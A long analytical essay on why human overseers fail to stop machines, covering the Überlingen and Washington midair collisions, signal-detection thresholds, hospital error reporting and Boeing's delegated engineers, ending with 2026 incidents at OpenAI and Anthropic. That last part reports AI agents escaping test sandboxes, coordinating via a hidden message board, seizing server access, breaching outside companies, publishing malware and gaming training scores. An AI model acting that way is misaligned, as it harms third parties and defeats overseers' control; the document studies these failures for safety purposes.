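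The Zurich controller spent much of the last few minutes before the collision handling a delayed Airbus on approach to the small airport at Friedrichshafen and trying to phone the airport. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the two other planes converging about two minutes before the collision, but they could not reach Zurich by phone. The Zurich controller noticed with about 43 seconds left and told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the jet's collision-avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, while the equivalent system in the cargo plane told its pilots to descend. The passenger jet's crew followed the controller, so both planes descended.

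The BFU found two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the crew kept descending against the instruction of their own collision-avoidance system. The systemic causes included contradictory international rules about those systems. In addition, Skyguide's management did not keep every open workstation staffed through the night and tolerated one controller working alone.

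The controller had few aircraft to look after, which is why it had seemed acceptable to leave him alone in the room. He was overloaded because he had to divide his attention between two screens and a broken telephone while maintenance had removed his warnings. A manager who set staffing by traffic alone would have missed this. The maintenance should have been a reason to keep the second controller in the room.

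### Washington: enough people, too much work

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB's official report is *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The board's chairwoman gave Congress its full analysis of the evidence in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

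One controller was handling both the airport's arrivals and departures and the helicopters passing through. In the 20 minutes before the collision, he had between 7 and 12 aircraft at a time. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had 10 aircraft. He thought about asking for another controller to take the helicopters, but one helicopter left the area and he carried on handling both. About 90 seconds before the collision he had 12 aircraft, and there were 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes.

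About two minutes before the collision, the controller had told the helicopter crew about the jet, and their instructor pilot replied that he could see it and would keep clear. An automatic alert sounded about 20 seconds before impact. The controller asked the crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it, but they missed part of the instruction because someone in the helicopter had pressed a microphone switch. The NTSB thought he should have warned both crews and told them which way to turn or whether to climb or descend. It suggested he asked a question because, under such pressure, this took less mental effort than composing a proper warning. An assistant controller, whose duties included watching for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing.

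The NTSB did not attribute the accident to a shortage of controllers, and it concluded that the decision to combine the two jobs "was not the result of insufficient staffing". The tower was below its target staffing level, but the number of people on duty that evening was adequate and complied with Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules. The supervisor had enough controllers present to separate the two jobs.

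The board did find that keeping the jobs combined had increased the controller's workload and harmed his performance, and that they should have been separate given the traffic. With another controller handling the helicopters, he would have had seven aircraft instead of 12. The board was more cautious about whether separating the jobs would have prevented the collision, concluding only that the helicopter crew "might have received" a more timely and effective warning.

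The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in its statement of probable cause. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. The air traffic system also relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other. The statement lists the tower team's high workload, and the lack of any process for assessing risk as conditions changed, as "additional causal factors". It lists an unsustainable rate of arrivals, and airline schedules that regularly strained the tower's workforce, as contributing factors. It does not list a shortage of staff on duty that night as either kind of factor.

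The pressure to land planes may have helped to create the conflict between the jet and the helicopter, as well as tiring people and making the conflict harder for anyone in the tower to notice. Controllers were sending some planes to another runway because the regional control centre had not spaced arrivals as far apart as the tower had asked. The jet was one of those planes, and its new approach crossed the helicopter route. *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the National Academies were calling for a comprehensive assessment of the airport's capacity.

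The NTSB could not find out why someone had combined the jobs earlier that day. The tower's rules had required staff to record the reason until June 2024, when a revision dropped the requirement. Some controllers also told investigators that they preferred to combine the jobs because they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague and had a better picture of the traffic, which may have been right on quiet evenings.

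Investigators cite a shortage of controllers as a cause when the evidence supports it. Two small planes collided at North Las Vegas Airport in July 2022, killing four people. The NTSB blamed pilot error, controllers' mistakes and staffing shortages, according to AVweb's *NTSB Final Report In On Fatal 2022 North Las Vegas Collision*. At Überlingen and Washington, by contrast, somebody else was available to help. An organisation can have enough people on the shift and still leave one person doing two jobs.

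### Too little to do

The supervisor in the Washington tower could have helped the overwhelmed controller, but he was probably not paying enough attention. He had been working various positions for over four hours, including more than two as supervisor. He told investigators that there had been no need to separate the jobs in the last hour because there was only one helicopter at a time, although five were on the frequency shortly before the collision. The NTSB concluded that he was probably less alert because of complacency and his long spell on duty. It cited a 1989 laboratory study in which people took longer to notice two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude after more than 90 minutes of watching.

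Cutting an overseer's workload can go too far. In *Malleable Attentional Resources Theory* (2002), Mark Young and Neville Stanton argued that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands very little of them. They tested this in a driving simulator, where participants did a second task on a screen. As more of the driving was automated, participants got fewer answers right for the time they spent looking at the screen, as if they had less attention to give. If this is correct, a driver whose car has done everything for an hour will be slow to use her spare capacity when she needs it. Other researchers explain the effects of boredom differently, and a simulator study cannot settle which explanation is right. The theory also does not easily explain why the volunteers who had only gauges to watch detected failures well, though they watched for just half an hour at a time.

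Adding a second person may also help less than expected. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people flying a simulator alone with two-person crews and found that the crews were no better at avoiding mistakes caused by relying on automation. One reason may be that each person leaves some of the checking to the other, as Hollnagel's reviewers do when they expect a colleague to look at the same output later.

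It probably matters whether the second person takes over part of the work or repeats it. In the invented example, a second reviewer raised the share of errors caught because each reviewer had half as many items and so more time for each. If both had glanced at the same 400 items, the gain would have been smaller, and it would have disappeared if each had relied on the other. In Washington, a second controller would have taken five of the 12 aircraft. On a quiet night with two aircraft, splitting the work this way would have left each controller watching one.

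## Why do people who suspect a problem let the machine carry on?

An overseer who has time to look and notices something odd may still do nothing about it. The Washington controller felt overwhelmed and thought about asking a colleague to take the helicopters, but he kept doing both jobs. People in his position are often unsure whether anything is wrong, and what they do depends partly on what will happen to them if they raise a false alarm.

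### The cost of a false stop

An overseer can make a false stop, which means halting a machine that was working properly, or she can miss a real danger. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, she should stop the machine whenever

chance of danger × cost of a miss > chance of safety × cost of a false stop

The chances here are her estimates after seeing the evidence. Signal detection theory separates that evidence from what she knew beforehand, which gives a formula for the best threshold, written β:

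β = (P(safe) ÷ P(danger)) × (cost of a false stop ÷ cost of a miss)

An operator should stop the machine when the evidence is more than β times as likely to occur in a dangerous case as in a safe one. The best value of β is the odds that a case is safe, multiplied by the ratio of the loss from a false stop to the loss from a miss.

Suppose that 1% of cases are dangerous and that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false stop. The odds of a safe case are 99 to 1, so β is 99 × 1/99, or 1. If her sensitivity (d′) is 2, as the radiologist's was at first, a β of 1 puts her threshold halfway between the peaks of the bell curves for safe and dangerous cases. She then catches 84% of the dangerous cases and wrongly stops 16% of the safe ones.

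If her employer makes a false stop feel ten times as bad to her, perhaps by having her justify each one to an angry director, β rises to 10 and her threshold moves up by ln(10) ÷ d′, or about 1.15 standard deviations. She then catches 44% of the dangers and stops under 2% of the safe cases, although she can tell dangerous cases from safe ones as well as before.

| In 10,000 cases | She feels the true costs | False stops feel ten times costlier |
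|---|---|---|
| She stops when danger seems more than | 1% likely | 9% likely |
| Dangers caught, out of 100 | 84 | 44 |
| False stops, out of 9,900 safe cases | 1,571 | 156 |
| Share of her stops that were justified | 5% | 22% |
| Share of all her decisions that were right | 84% | 98% |

She now misses 56 dangers, up from 16. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false stop, the total harm has risen by about 80%. Her manager might well think she has improved, though, because she is right more often and bothers people less.

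The example assumes that the two bell curves have equal width, that correct decisions carry no penalty, that she knows how common danger is, and that she chooses the threshold that minimises the penalties she feels. Real overseers don't do this calculation and may move their thresholds less than the formula predicts. The factor of ten is also invented, so the example is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

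### Overruled, outranked or one of several

Other obstacles can raise the threshold in the same way. One is formal authority that managers don't respect in practice. Suppose managers override half of the overseer's stops. Each stop now prevents half as much harm on average, but she still has to argue for each one. This doubles β to 2, and she tries to stop 74% of the dangerous cases. Managers override half of those attempts, so she succeeds in only 37% of the dangerous cases.

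People also hold back because they believe someone else will act. If a reviewer thinks a colleague will catch nine out of ten of the dangers she lets through, letting one through seems only a tenth as harmful, so β rises to 10 and she catches 44% of dangers. If the colleague thinks the same about her and they make their mistakes independently, together they catch 69%, whereas a single reviewer who knew she was alone would catch 84%. This may partly explain why two-person crews in the simulator experiment did no better than people flying alone.

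*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) describes a heart patient who was given a bag of lidocaine, which treats irregular heartbeats, instead of heparin, which prevents clots. At least six health professionals had been responsible for the patient before an evening nurse noticed the error. They may have relied on each other to check the bag, or been too busy to read the label.

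Deference to rank is harder to criticise, because senior people usually know more. If an experienced surgeon sees no problem, a junior colleague has some reason to think she is mistaken. She should treat his opinion as evidence about the patient, without giving it extra weight because he has power over her career. That is difficult, particularly when she has only a few seconds to decide whether to speak.

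### Anaesthesiologists who didn't want to cancel

An anaesthesiologist can prevent an operation by refusing to put the patient to sleep. In 1994, David Gaba and colleagues published a survey of how production pressure affects such decisions. They sent questionnaires to 647 anaesthesiologists in California, and about 300 (47%) replied. According to AHRQ PSNet, 49% of respondents had seen a colleague under pressure to give anaesthesia in a way that they considered unsafe given the urgency of the case, for example in elective operations on patients whom nobody had properly evaluated.

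Some of the pressure came from surgeons, who urged anaesthesiologists to go ahead with cases or to hurry. But respondents also put pressure on themselves to get along with surgeons and avoid delays. So even if a hospital forbade surgeons to apply pressure, its anaesthesiologists might still be reluctant to cancel cases. Those whose pay depended on the number of cases perceived some of the pressure differently from those on a salary, which suggests that money had some influence.

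The 49% does not measure how often patients were in danger, because one incident in a long career could be enough for a yes, and several respondents may have had the same incident in mind. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply, although those who answered the first mailing did not differ systematically from those who answered the second. A later survey of trainees, reported by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), found similar pressures but had a low response rate, and the effect of those pressures on patients remained unclear. APSF's *Production Pressure and Anesthesia Professionals* calls the threat "so far, unyielding" after more than 20 years of the foundation's work on it.

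### Better-led units, more errors

An overseer who misses something can still help colleagues by telling them about it. Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, expected fewer drug errors in hospital units with better leadership and teamwork. She studied eight randomly selected units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. Separately, 159 of 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

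Edmondson found that hospital units whose members rated their nurse manager higher for coaching had more detected errors. The rank correlation was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Correlations were similar for members' ratings of their unit's performance and the quality of their relationships. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and ordinary hospital units seem unlikely to differ tenfold in actual carelessness.

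Edmondson's explanation was that people in the better-led units were more willing to reveal errors. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. This ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors, although one unit was clearly out of place. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine quotes another nurse who "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad".

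Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports and 0.31 with errors that investigators also found in charts. We would expect this if leadership affected reporting more than it affected the errors themselves. But with only eight units, the gap could easily be due to chance. The survey's measure of willingness to report also had a weaker correlation with error rates (0.55), which was not statistically significant. Edmondson acknowledged that nobody could separate the errors people made from the errors they revealed, so the study cannot establish that the open units were safer.

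Edmondson later developed this idea into psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes or raise concerns without being punished or humiliated. Her 1996 study is about revealing errors and did not measure whether staff were quicker to stop something dangerous. The two are probably related, because both involve drawing attention to a problem and risking looking foolish. Her results also support Reason's emphasis on a reporting culture and cast doubt on accident statistics that depend on people reporting their own mistakes.

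### Just culture and who draws the line

Punishing people for missing a danger can make them quicker to stop the machine, but it also gives them a reason to hide their misses, and then nobody learns from the ones that happen to cause no harm. According to the threshold formula, the threshold depends only on how bad a false stop feels relative to a miss. An employer who has made false stops feel ten times worse could therefore restore the original threshold by punishing misses ten times as harshly. Fear of blame can lower the threshold in this way. In a 2018 survey of 7,887 doctors in the UK, 55% worried about being unfairly blamed for system failures, and 49% said they practised defensively. Defensive doctors tend to order extra tests, so they act on weaker signs of danger.

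Just culture is a policy meant to avoid this. It protects people who report honest errors but still holds people to account for reckless conduct. Discipline depends on what someone did and could have known, not on how much harm followed. Someone who makes an honest mistake gets training or support, even if the consequences were terrible, while someone who behaves recklessly may lose their job even if nobody was hurt.

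The law treated Uber's drivers very differently. Uber caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule and dismissed or retrained them, while the driver whose car killed someone was convicted of a crime and became Elish's example of a moral crumple zone. A just culture would have treated the same conduct the same way whether or not anyone died, which would probably have meant stricter treatment of the other 18.

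A just culture also has to protect overseers who stop a machine in good faith and turn out to be wrong. Like employees who report near misses, they give the company useful information at some risk to themselves. If the policy covers only near-miss reports, stopping a machine that is working properly remains as risky for the overseer as before.

The main dispute is about who decides whether conduct was honest or reckless. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, has argued that this matters more than where the line between them is drawn, because recklessness is someone's judgement of an act. An overseer's manager may be judging a shortcut that his own schedule encouraged, and calling the overseer reckless would clear him. Colleagues know the work better but may be too lenient. A prosecutor is independent of the company but need not follow its policy and may know little about the work.

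One test of blame, used by James Reason, is whether a similarly qualified colleague would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing one person will not fix the problem. The test reduces hindsight bias, but it works badly where breaking the rules has become normal. If everybody in a control room silences an alarm without reading it, by this test none of them is to blame. That may be fair to the operators, but somebody still has to be held accountable for how the practice became normal.

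### Boeing's delegated engineers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough staff to check every aircraft design itself, so it delegates much of the work. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), more than 1,000 Boeing employees, known as "unit members", approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the agency's behalf. The law requires them to do this work independently of Boeing, but the company pays them and decides whether to promote them. If one of them refuses to approve an aircraft, the delay costs Boeing money.

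Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after automated flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A Business Jet Traveler article on a congressional investigation describes several cases in which Boeing's representatives did not pass on safety information to the FAA. In 2016, one of them raised concerns with Boeing, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, but did not tell the FAA. Boeing did not change the design adequately.

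The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) attributes the crashes to engineers' faulty technical assumptions, Boeing managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Fear among engineers is therefore too simple an explanation. An engineer who shares a faulty assumption does not suspect a problem, so protecting her from retaliation will not help her see it.

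The evidence of pressure in Boeing's factories is more direct. The FAA (2020) proposed penalties of $1.25 million, saying that managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant had put undue pressure on members of the unit that inspects and certifies aircraft, or interfered with their work. According to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020), the allegations included harassing people to inspect aircraft faster and threatening to replace them. The FAA also said that after one manager reported undue pressure, Boeing retaliated by refusing to interview the manager for a promotion. Yet the agency found that the unit members had fulfilled their duty to make sure the aircraft were safe before certifying them.

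Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that 35% raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence in a 2021 FAA survey of Boeing employees about their independence. Stars and Stripes (2021) quotes an FAA official who wrote that the programme's structure gave "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence". Boeing reorganised the programme that year to separate its management from the design engineers and business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom unit members could approach for advice.

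### What the 2024 panel found

Congress ordered an independent review after the MAX crashes. A panel that included experts from NASA and the FAA spent a year reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven staff surveys, and conducting over 250 interviews. In its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (February 2024), the panel thought that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and whom to furlough first.

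Some engineers had a new supervisor "on paper" but had little or no contact with that person and still reported to their old one. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA. Some unit members said their managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns. FAA staff described cases in which their own managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members, who represented the FAA, and the FAA team overseeing them, without consulting either.

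Boeing set up a confidential reporting system called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to report concerns to their managers. The FAA's expert panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded or resolved those concerns. Managers who controlled pay and promotion could be asked to investigate safety reports, including those from within their own reporting chain. Some employees hesitated to report because of this, which illustrates the problem with letting managers decide what behaviour is acceptable in a just culture.

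Boeing's executives had weak financial reasons to care about safety. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual incentive award for 2022. The long-term incentive scheme required executives to complete safety training, which is much less of a burden to them than a late delivery. In August 2023, Boeing changed the wording of its safety policy from "we make safety our top priority" to "safety is our foundation". It is hard to know whether the new wording affected anyone's behaviour.

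The panel relied mainly on interviews and did not report how many people described each problem, so its findings cannot show how common retaliation was. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel also put the burden of proof on Boeing. It asked for measurements of whether the changes to the ODA programme had worked, and Boeing provided none. This suggests that Boeing itself didn't know whether the changes had worked, though it does not prove that they failed.

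### Since the panel's report

Boeing said it had taken important steps to encourage employees to speak up, "but there is more work to do" (Skift, *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*). The FAA cut Boeing's deadline for an action plan from six months to 90 days, according to Senator Cantwell's office (2024), and in September 2024 it accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

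Other official reports that year were less encouraging. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) obtained the results of Boeing's May staff survey, in which only 47% of respondents answered favourably to the statement "Schedule pressures do not cause my team to lower our standards." The other 53% may include people who had no opinion, so the result does not show that most teams lowered their standards. In October the transport department's inspector general published an audit that, according to AIN's *DOT IG* (2024), found the FAA's efforts to resolve production problems and address allegations of undue pressure at Boeing were "not effective".

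The FAA (2025) then proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Many concerned factory quality, including some connected with the panel that blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024. The FAA also found that a unit member had decided that a 737 MAX did not comply with the standards, and that a Boeing employee had pressed the member to sign it off anyway so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The violations took place during the year-long expert review, which was examining this kind of pressure.

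Boeing said it was reviewing the proposed penalties and continuing to strengthen its safety culture, according to Claims Journal (2025). It paid the full amount in January 2026. BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026) quotes Senator Richard Blumenthal's earlier complaint that companies like Boeing absorb such fines as "the cost of doing business". In November 2026, Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reported that the inspector general was starting another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers. Meanwhile, the FAA was giving Boeing back some authority to certify aircraft.

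The Boeing evidence establishes that delegated engineers were put under pressure and that this continued after the company reorganised. It is much weaker evidence of how often they gave in. In the 2020 cases the FAA found that the engineers had not given in, and in the 2025 case the member had at least recognised that the aircraft did not comply. But regulators are more likely to hear about pressure from someone who resisted it than from someone who signed and kept quiet, so the known cases may make the system look more robust than it is.

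### Can an overseer stop too often?

An overseer's threshold for stopping the machine can also be too low. If her employer made a miss feel ten times as bad as it really is, then with the same sensitivity as before she would catch 98% of the dangers but also stop 56% of the safe cases. The total loss would be exactly as high as when she was too reluctant to stop, because the needless stops would cause as much loss as the extra misses did.

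Even at the best threshold in the example, she makes about 19 false stops for every danger she catches. Managers who have to respond to that many may start to override her automatically, as clinicians do with drug warnings, which would leave her with formal authority but no practical power to stop the machine.

Boeing's managers could argue that some inspectors were too cautious. An aircraft can breach a standard and still be unlikely to crash, and a late delivery harms an airline and its passengers. If a miss in the example did only about ten times as much harm as a false stop, a β of 10 would be right, and her employer's pressure would have corrected a threshold that was too low. So anyone who criticises an organisation for discouraging stops needs some idea of how much harm misses and false stops do.

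The company is a poor judge of whether the standard is too strict, though, because it pays for the delays while passengers bear most of the risk of a missed fault. Even if the standard is too strict, pressuring individuals is a bad way to correct it. An employer can openly ask the regulator to change it for every aircraft. Pressuring one inspector to sign for one aircraft leaves the standard unchanged and teaches her colleagues that they may be pressured too if they apply it.

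Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. If better training, more time or clearer information raised the overseer's d′ from 2 to 3, she could catch 93% of the dangers while stopping only 7% of the safe cases. The total cost would fall by more than half, and she would have fewer false stops to defend.

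## What part did pressure and culture play in the 2026 incidents at AI developers?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was running the agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Developers switch off some safeguards in such tests to find out the most a model can do, and they rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to keep the model away from real systems. OpenAI's staff had seen signs well before the breach that the isolation was failing. Later that month Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own test logs and found that Claude had also broken into outside organisations' systems, apparently without anyone at the company noticing.

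### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI gave dates for much of what its staff saw and did.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | On 5 July the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the message board |
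| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server | Staff took the server offline and blocked the weaknesses they knew of, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
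| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a breach the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on internal systems | Staff investigated and began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Some credentials that the agents had collected were ones that Hugging Face had already replaced after its breach | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

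The breach ran from 11 to 13 July and began two weeks after the on-call staff had let the test continue. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible only after the victim, Hugging Face, had announced the attack publicly. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* dates the first clues in OpenAI's logs to the weekend of 18 and 19 July, also after that announcement.

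The safety driver in Tempe was looking away from the road, but at OpenAI somebody noticed a sign of trouble on at least three occasions before the breach. Oversight failed at the later steps, because people misjudged how serious the signs were and what some of them knew did not reach those who could have acted on it.

OpenAI's account of the 27 June decision gives no reasons for it, but at least two explanations would fit. The first is that the responders couldn't tell this case was dangerous. Agents in a hacking test scan and probe systems all day, so an alert that would cause alarm in an accounts department could look routine, and the responders may not have heard what the other team had seen in May. The second is that they recognised some danger but were reluctant to stop the test because that would delay results their colleagues were waiting for. The first explanation would point to poor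 support and the second to production pressure, but both lead to the same advice.

Nobody outside the company can apply Reason's test, whether a colleague would have done the same, without knowing what the on-call staff had been told. Blaming the staff without that knowledge could easily make them another moral crumple zone.

The response on 5 July is easier to interpret. One team had seen the message board in May, and the responders of 27 June had also come across it. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July incident were not aware of the board or its significance. They saw a compromised server, repaired it quickly and let the tests restart two days later. The repair happened to erase the message board, but agents had made a new one by 8 July. If the leaders had known that agents on separate tasks were helping each other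 reach the internet, they would have had a much better reason to keep the tests closed.

No technical obstacle kept that knowledge from them. The May sighting seems not to have been passed from one department to another, much like the warning from Ignalina before Chernobyl. Westrum would expect this in a bureaucratic organisation.

What happened at OpenAI only loosely resembles the normalisation of deviance over foam loss at NASA. Agents did break the rules repeatedly while the tests went on, but OpenAI had about six weeks to get used to this, compared with NASA's two decades. OpenAI's staff also treated the July compromise as an emergency as soon as they found it.

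Stopping the work was also slow, even once everyone wanted to stop. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models by 23 July, but it then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. It is now centralising its incident response and developing a tool to halt tests across the whole company. Since that tool is still in development, the on-call staff in June probably had no quick and reliable way to stop every run.

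OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it devoted the report to technical lessons and said it was reviewing its handling of such incidents separately. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour rather than managers' decisions, which the NTSB did examine in the Tempe case.

### How good is the evidence of pressure?

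The most direct evidence that deadlines mattered comes from internal emails reported by The New York Times. *OpenAI'da yapay zeka güvenliği ihmal edildi*, a summary of the story in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, describes two OpenAI employees who warned senior executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. But managers told staff to finish the tests as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said the company had added no safety measures despite their warning.

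If the summary is accurate, employees asked for closer oversight and managers put a release date first. Emails written at the time are better evidence than people's memories after a scandal. But the summary is one newspaper's account of another's, and it doesn't include the emails' dates, which matter because a warning sent in June would be far more relevant to the breach than one sent in August.

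The argument has another gap. OpenAI says the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that it never meant to release, so no launch date can have applied to it directly. The second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. The two shared infrastructure, so pressure to finish testing one could have made staff reluctant to interrupt work on both, but that is a guess.

An interview in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) is better sourced, though less specific. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, confirmed that its leaders had several times declared a "code red", telling employees to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on one goal. The latest came in December 2025, two weeks after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best on some measures. Chen spoke on the record about his own company, so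 there is little reason to doubt that competition could change what its staff worked on. He did not say that they dropped any safety work, and the interview took place about six months before the June alert.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, a similar conflict arose in 2024, when the company completed its safety tests of that model in one week and some members of the safety team felt pressed to meet management's launch date. A representative of the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks acknowledged that the time had been short but said the tests had been done.

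Tech Brew summarises a New Yorker investigation which argued that OpenAI had abandoned its early commitment to put safety first. The evidence included memos compiled by its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and over 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former safety lead. Notes written at the time are valuable, but Amodei now runs Anthropic and has an interest in the comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* reports that, in the same New Yorker article, chief executive Sam Altman explained the loss of safety researchers by saying that his "vibes" didn't fit much "traditional A.I.-safety stuff". The remark is relevant because staff's view of their managers' attitudes is part of safety climate, but it is weak evidence about why an on-call decision was made on a particular day in June.

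### A safety lead resigns

David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model releases and helped draft its framework for judging whether a model is too risky to release, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. On 3 October, days after resigning, he explained why in an essay in The Atlantic. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks the technology requires. OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems, then strengthens the safeguards. Robinson believes that this approach makes periodic failures inevitable and that they are becoming more serious as models improve.

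Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI prepared its launches. But the passages in Mint concern the company's general approach, and his job was to report on safety, so he may have known no more than other employees about the June alert. He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, which is a reason to expect his case to be well presented but not a reason to think it false.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible because everything was moving so fast. If so, the pace of work made it harder for a senior safety employee to argue that it was too fast.

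OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had recently done so with GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling the release on 28 September after the model performed poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That decision put safety ahead of the schedule, but it came ten weeks after OpenAI had connected its agents with the breach, when the company was under intense scrutiny. It is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's priorities in September than in June.

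Departures are weak evidence in general, because satisfied employees tend to stay and don't publish essays about their reasons. The departures also aren't confined to OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September with a public warning about the speed of AI development.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. Even if they were, colleagues who don't know what the three did may become more cautious about sharing concerns, which would be especially risky at a company that has just missed several warnings.

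### What Anthropic failed to see

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and on 30 July it disclosed three breaches. Anthropic has since described a fourth, which happened in January but which it found only in August. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts (logs of a model's reasoning and actions) but missed the batch containing this case. Staff came across the batch while collecting files for METR, which will investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

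In the most worrying run, the model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In the January case, the model broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so somebody watching live would have had plenty of time to step in. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored only some high-risk tests in real time. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

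OpenAI's staff misjudged the warnings they saw, whereas Anthropic's staff apparently received none. Of the three organisational causes, poor support best fits Anthropic's case, because the people responsible for these tests lacked the tools and information to oversee them.

The same outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. This was the immediate cause, and Anthropic says its own internal security played no part in the three breaches it disclosed in July. It also admits that it relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and calls the incidents partly "a failure of operational security". It now expects partners to verify before every test that the sandbox is sealed, a check that required no scientific advance. The partner's mistake does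 not explain why nobody at Anthropic found out for so long.

The clearest sign of production pressure at Anthropic is that, by spring 2026, it was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than it could vet them. These are automatically scored practice tasks, which models attempt in large numbers as part of their training. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks for human review, but reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training longer. Overloaded reviewers often make this mistake, although Anthropic does not say how much time its reviewers had.

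Staff also discovered that some training runs had accidentally used a model's private reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is really doing. While tracing the problem to several misconfigurations, staff found other faults that Reason would have called latent conditions, which came from messy code accumulating over time.

Managers acted on what they knew before the breaches came to light. In February they discarded three days of training after a model had begun to game its scoring. In April they froze changes to the practice tasks for about a month, during which staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. These steps make it unlikely that the company cared only about output. But the security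 effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and all four breaches happened in tests that an outside partner had built.

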